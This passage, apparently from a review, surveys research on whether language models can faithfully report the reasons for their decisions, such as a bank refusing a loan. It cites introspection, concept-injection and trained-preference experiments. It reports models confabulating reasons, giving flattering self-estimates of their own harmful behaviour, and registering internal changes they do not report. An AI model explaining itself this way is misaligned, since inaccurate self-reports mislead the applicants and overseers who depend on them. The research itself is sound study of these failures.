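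Later research gives a more favourable picture of people's ability to report their reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent and then say how much each of nine features had influenced them. In two studies, the stated weights had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights that best fitted the choices. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw all the choices and were paid for accuracy did worse than the people who had made them. The comparison between models did not include outsiders this well informed.

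The stocking experiment may also have failed to test introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment concerns what caused the shoppers' decision process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. The pairs were identical, but if their position made a shopper think the right-hand pair felt softer, she may have been correct to give softness as her reason. Similarly, the order of the options may affect a model's answer without being the model's reason for it.

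None of this excuses a model's false explanation. An applicant who sends three years of accounts for nothing is no better off because a loan officer might have misled her too. Nisbett and Wilson took their results as a reason to rely less on what people say about themselves, which does little to support relying on equally unreliable machines. Models are also easier to test than loan officers. Peters argues that people work to live up to the reasons they have given, which models do not do.

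The shoppers still had preferences and the students still had beliefs about detergents, even when they misreported what had influenced them. Similarly, a model's failure to explain a decision correctly does not show that it had no reason for it.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026) doubt that current tests can settle whether self-explanations are faithful. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer because of a missing comma, or fall back on general knowledge when testers delete the words it cited. They propose also judging explanations by actionability, meaning whether the explanations help people make better decisions. Researchers could measure this by comparing the decisions people make with and without an explanation.

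Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing would not be enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that people often find models' explanations persuasive even when the answers are wrong. They also insist that actionability is "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", because it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation. But if the tests of faithfulness are as poor as they think, nobody can tell which explanations are safe to act on. The test by Mayne and colleagues addresses some of these complaints, because it mostly uses real records and estimates the effect of randomness for two of the models.

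Faithfulness hardly matters for one of the uses they recommend. A model can set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor, who can check each point against the patient. Sarkar recommends a similar use, with a disclaimer that the text does not explain the model's earlier answer. A loan officer who makes her own decisions could use a model's remark that an applicant's deposits halved every winter, whether or not this had affected the model's recommendation. But an applicant whom the model has already refused needs to know what would have changed the result, and she cannot learn that from an explanation that is wrong about the model.

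## Whether a model's stated reason comes from the reason it names

A model can name the right reason for a decision without drawing on that reason. Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant because her deposits are irregular, and says so. Banks often refuse people for that reason, so the model might have written the same sentence if her postcode had caused the refusal. Its report would then be faithful in her case only because its decision happened to follow the usual pattern. A report is grounded if the state or process it describes causes it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that a model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because developers trained it to say so, without examining its own design. Such a report is accurate but may not be grounded.

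Researchers cannot tell whether a report is grounded just by changing the application and asking again. If they replace the irregular deposits with steady ones, the model can read the new figures when it writes its explanation and work out what a bank would say about them. Researchers have to either keep the text fixed and change something inside the network, or give the model reasons that common sense could not supply and then find where in the network its reports come from.

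### Preferences that nobody could guess

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, gave language models random preferences, using a method that Dillon Plunkett and colleagues had introduced in 2025. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses among products of one kind. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses washing machines, and Prometheus chooses hotels. Five attributes describe each product. The experiment works as follows:

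1. A program draws five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character, then rescales them so that the largest is 100 or −100.
2. It generates pairs of products and calculates which one the character should prefer.
3. The researchers train the model on these choices. The model sees the two products and the answer "A" or "B", but never the weights.
4. They give the trained model new pairs and infer which weights best fit its choices.
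5. In a separate conversation, they ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. It cannot look back at its choices, and it has had no training on such reports.

The value of a product *x* to a character is

U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight on attribute *i*, and the fraction puts the attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Prometheus has the weights 60 for distance from the city centre, −25 for room size, 40 for guest rating, 100 for noise and −80 for the building's age. A central, quiet hotel with scaled values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 is worth 12 − 15 + 36 + 10 − 8 = 35. A remote, noisy one with values of 0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 is worth 42 − 10 + 20 + 80 − 16 = 116, so the model learns to choose the noisy hotel.

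The researchers compare three sets of weights: the true ones, the behavioural ones that fit the model's choices, and the ones it reports. In this invented example, the model makes the same choices early and late in training but reports different weights:

| Attribute | True | Behavioural | Reported early | Reported late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 60 | 30 | −60 | 10 |
| Room size | −25 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
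| Guest rating | 40 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise | 100 | 100 | −80 | 70 |
| Age of building | −80 | −60 | −40 | −40 |

Decision performance is the correlation between the true and behavioural weights, here 0.93. Faithfulness is the correlation between the behavioural and reported weights, which is 0.05 for the early report and 0.90 for the late one. The early report describes what most travellers want. If Prometheus had shared their tastes, the report would have scored well without the model using anything it had learned about him. Even before any training on the characters, all but the smallest model scored above chance on faithfulness, and Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

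In the main experiment, with Qwen3-32B, decision performance was 0.82 at an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), while faithfulness was about 0.25. By a later checkpoint, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. The model had learned to describe preferences that nobody had ever described to it. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose almost as well, but their reports did not become faithful. Two of them had negative faithfulness scores, meaning that their reports tended to run opposite to their choices, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

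### Where the choice and the report come from

High faithfulness shows that the late reports do not come from common sense, but it does not show that the choices and the reports have the same source. The model might have stored the preferences twice, once for choosing and once for reporting. To find out, Atkinson and colleagues looked at where training had put the preferences. Training left the network's original weights unchanged and added a small set of new weights, called an adapter, to each layer, so everything the model had learned about the characters was in the adapter.

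They switched off the adapter one layer at a time, starting from either end, and recorded the layer at which the choices and reports stopped matching the true preferences. In the late checkpoint, this happened five or six layers nearer the start of the network. The researchers suggest that a network already has some machinery for putting things into words, which can use a preference only if the preference is available early enough.

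The researchers tested this idea by controlling where a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, could store what it learned. Its reports were unfaithful when they trained all 40 layers, but became markedly more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never produced comparable faithfulness, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer weights to train. This is the stronger of the two results because the researchers chose which layers could learn.

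They then tried to tell faithful models from unfaithful ones without reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. Both adapters chose well, but only the late one reported faithfully. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and to the reports. The attribution similarity is the cosine between these two lists of estimates. It is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions, and around 0 if the lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

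These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of that effect. So in a faithful model, much of what produces the choice also produces the report, which is good evidence of grounding.

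Researchers cannot yet use the measure to certify an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap. A faithful model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, whose accurate reports come from another source. The difference in similarity between the groups could also partly reflect some other effect of longer training, because every faithful model was built on the late checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the early checkpoint. Among 100 characters within the early checkpoint alone, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

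### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's experiments, which first appeared online in October 2025, change a network's activity while the text stays the same. To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its activity and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the bread pattern while the model processed the question and wrote its answer, a method called concept injection. The model cannot tell from the text which trials these are.

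When the injection used the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed it and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports that the released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

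Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the explanation of a decision. Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the answer an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had injected the bread pattern before the forced answer. Injecting the pattern afterwards did not have this effect, so the model's report about its intention depended on its earlier internal activity, as a grounded report should. However, the model also made up a story about why bread had come to mind, and the why is what a refused applicant would want to know.

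### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two of the largest open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54 per cent of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32 per cent, and neither raised a false alarm. They named the right concept much less often, on at most 14 per cent of trials for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama. Three out of four of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Partial recognition should instead have produced guesses related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify what it is.

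They also found that injection can make a model agree with other strange claims. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even in settings where this did not happen, it sometimes claimed to feel that it had hands. It claimed to detect an injection more often than it claimed to have hands, so these controls explain only part of the effect.

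Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect interference with their internal activity specifically or just anything unusual. They added trials that left this activity alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed Lindsey's original test often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer, the models could not tell the two kinds of interference apart. Passing Lindsey's test may therefore require only a general sense that something is wrong.

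Some internal changes are very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of the model OLMo 3 32B for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. It answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time when they disturbed the first layer, but 37.7 per cent when they disturbed a layer slightly further in. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. A probe could locate the disturbance better than chance even in an untrained network with random weights. A model that passes this test may be detecting an obvious trace, and the cause of a decision such as a loan refusal might not leave one.

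Other results suggest that models can detect more than their answers to the standard question show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that suppressing the activity associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that an injection removed before the question was asked still influenced the probabilities that the model Qwen-32B gave to possible answers. A model might therefore register a change and still answer that it noticed nothing.

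### Changes that models did not report

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found this gap between internal activity and report in smaller models. The study altered the internal activity of eight open models as they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. It compared their answers with those from sham runs, in which nothing was altered, so a model could not score well by always saying yes.

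Ferrara measured how often an altered run received a higher detection score than a sham run, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Two models with about seven billion parameters each scored 0.5007 together on more than 11,000 pairs of runs. In a smaller test, all eight models also showed no overall ability to tell the runs apart.

Both models contained information about the alteration that they could have reported. Probes detected it with 96 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in the other, and made no errors in the deeper layers that Ferrara examined. Before training on this task, one of the models always answered that nothing had changed, but it was less confident when something had. After training, a version of that model identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a new test.

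These results show that finding a reason inside a network, even with a perfect probe, is no evidence that the model can report it. They do not contradict Lindsey's results, because Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion parameters and the alterations did not correspond to recognisable concepts.

### Whether a model has an advantage over outsiders

Much of the dispute concerns privileged access. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, and found that they were better at this than other models trained on the same examples. The comparison controls for what any model could learn from those examples. But the other models may have been different enough to find the task harder.

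In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for such differences. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability and, separately, asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from different random starting weights. The researchers found that the more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and that being the same model gave no extra advantage. They did not train the models to predict their own behavior, so the result leaves open whether such training can create an advantage.

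A model's stated reason does not always come from the reason it names. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and trained each on the same information about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

The definition of introspection is also in dispute. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a report is introspective if it gives insight into a model's inner workings and is based on the model's activity at the time. Its test case was a model that wrote a sentence and inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that anyone could make this inference from the sentence. In its experiments, models guessed their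 own temperature no better than other models did or than chance. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting was.

A model can also work out the right answer about its own state from the input alone. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reported that models could monitor which of two competing answers, such as Paris and Rome, was dominant in their activity. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome", and it predicted the category at least as well as the models did. The models may still have had access to their own states, but they did not need it to get their score.

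In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) controlled for general knowledge of how AI models behave. They asked models, including recent ones from leading laboratories, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their measured behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but was 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. On average, they estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than that of a typical AI agent.

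This is harder than explaining a decision the model has just made, where Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. Their result is more relevant to an applicant asking about one decision. Blandfort and Pawar studied the kind of question a bank would ask its model to find out whether it discriminates.

A report can be grounded even if the model knows no more than an outsider. Atkinson and colleagues inferred each character's behavioural weights from 16 of the model's choices, as any outsider could, and judged the model's reports against those weights. Their experiment could therefore show that the model's choices and reports shared a source, but not that the model knew more than an outsider.

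Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires not only privileged access but also a report that comes from a representation of the internal state, rather than just being an effect of that state. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeds some threshold. Its reports could be reliable even though it doesn't represent its own state. Lindsey accepts a similar condition and has only indirect evidence that Claude meets it. The condition seems too strict for explaining a loan decision. A smoke alarm doesn't represent its own state either, but people are right to act on it if smoke sets it off and burnt toast rarely does.

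### From trained preferences to a refused loan

These experiments come close to grounding a belief explanation but do not test one. Atkinson and colleagues studied reports of how much an attribute counted in a choice, which is more like one of Malle's valuings than a belief. The prompt stated how noisy each hotel was, so the model did not have to judge this itself. The explanation "I took your income to be unstable" instead reports a conclusion that a model has to draw from the application. The model's preferences also may not reduce to five numbers that add up neatly.

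Concept injection is less closely related to belief. On Chalmers's distinction, a model can have an active "bread" concept without believing anything about bread. Even if a model can detect an injected "unstable" pattern, it may not be able to report that it judged someone's income to be unstable, let alone that this judgement was its reason for refusing her.

A model explaining an ordinary decision can also use its earlier written reasoning, a source that these experiments excluded. If it writes out its reasoning before refusing a loan, for example, it can later reread what it wrote. Lindsey would not call this introspection, because the report comes through the model's own output. But such a report would serve the applicant as well as an introspective one, provided that the written reasoning led to the refusal.

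To test a belief explanation directly, a bank's engineers would first have to find an internal state that roughly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief that the applicant's income is unstable. They could then weaken that state without changing the application. If the refusal disappears and the model stops citing her income, the belief affects both the decision and the report. The engineers would also need to remove the influence of her postcode. If that reverses the decision when the model had cited her income, its stated reason was at best incomplete. Guo and colleagues came closest to this test when they altered a model's internal activity, but they had planted the influence themselves and named it in the question.
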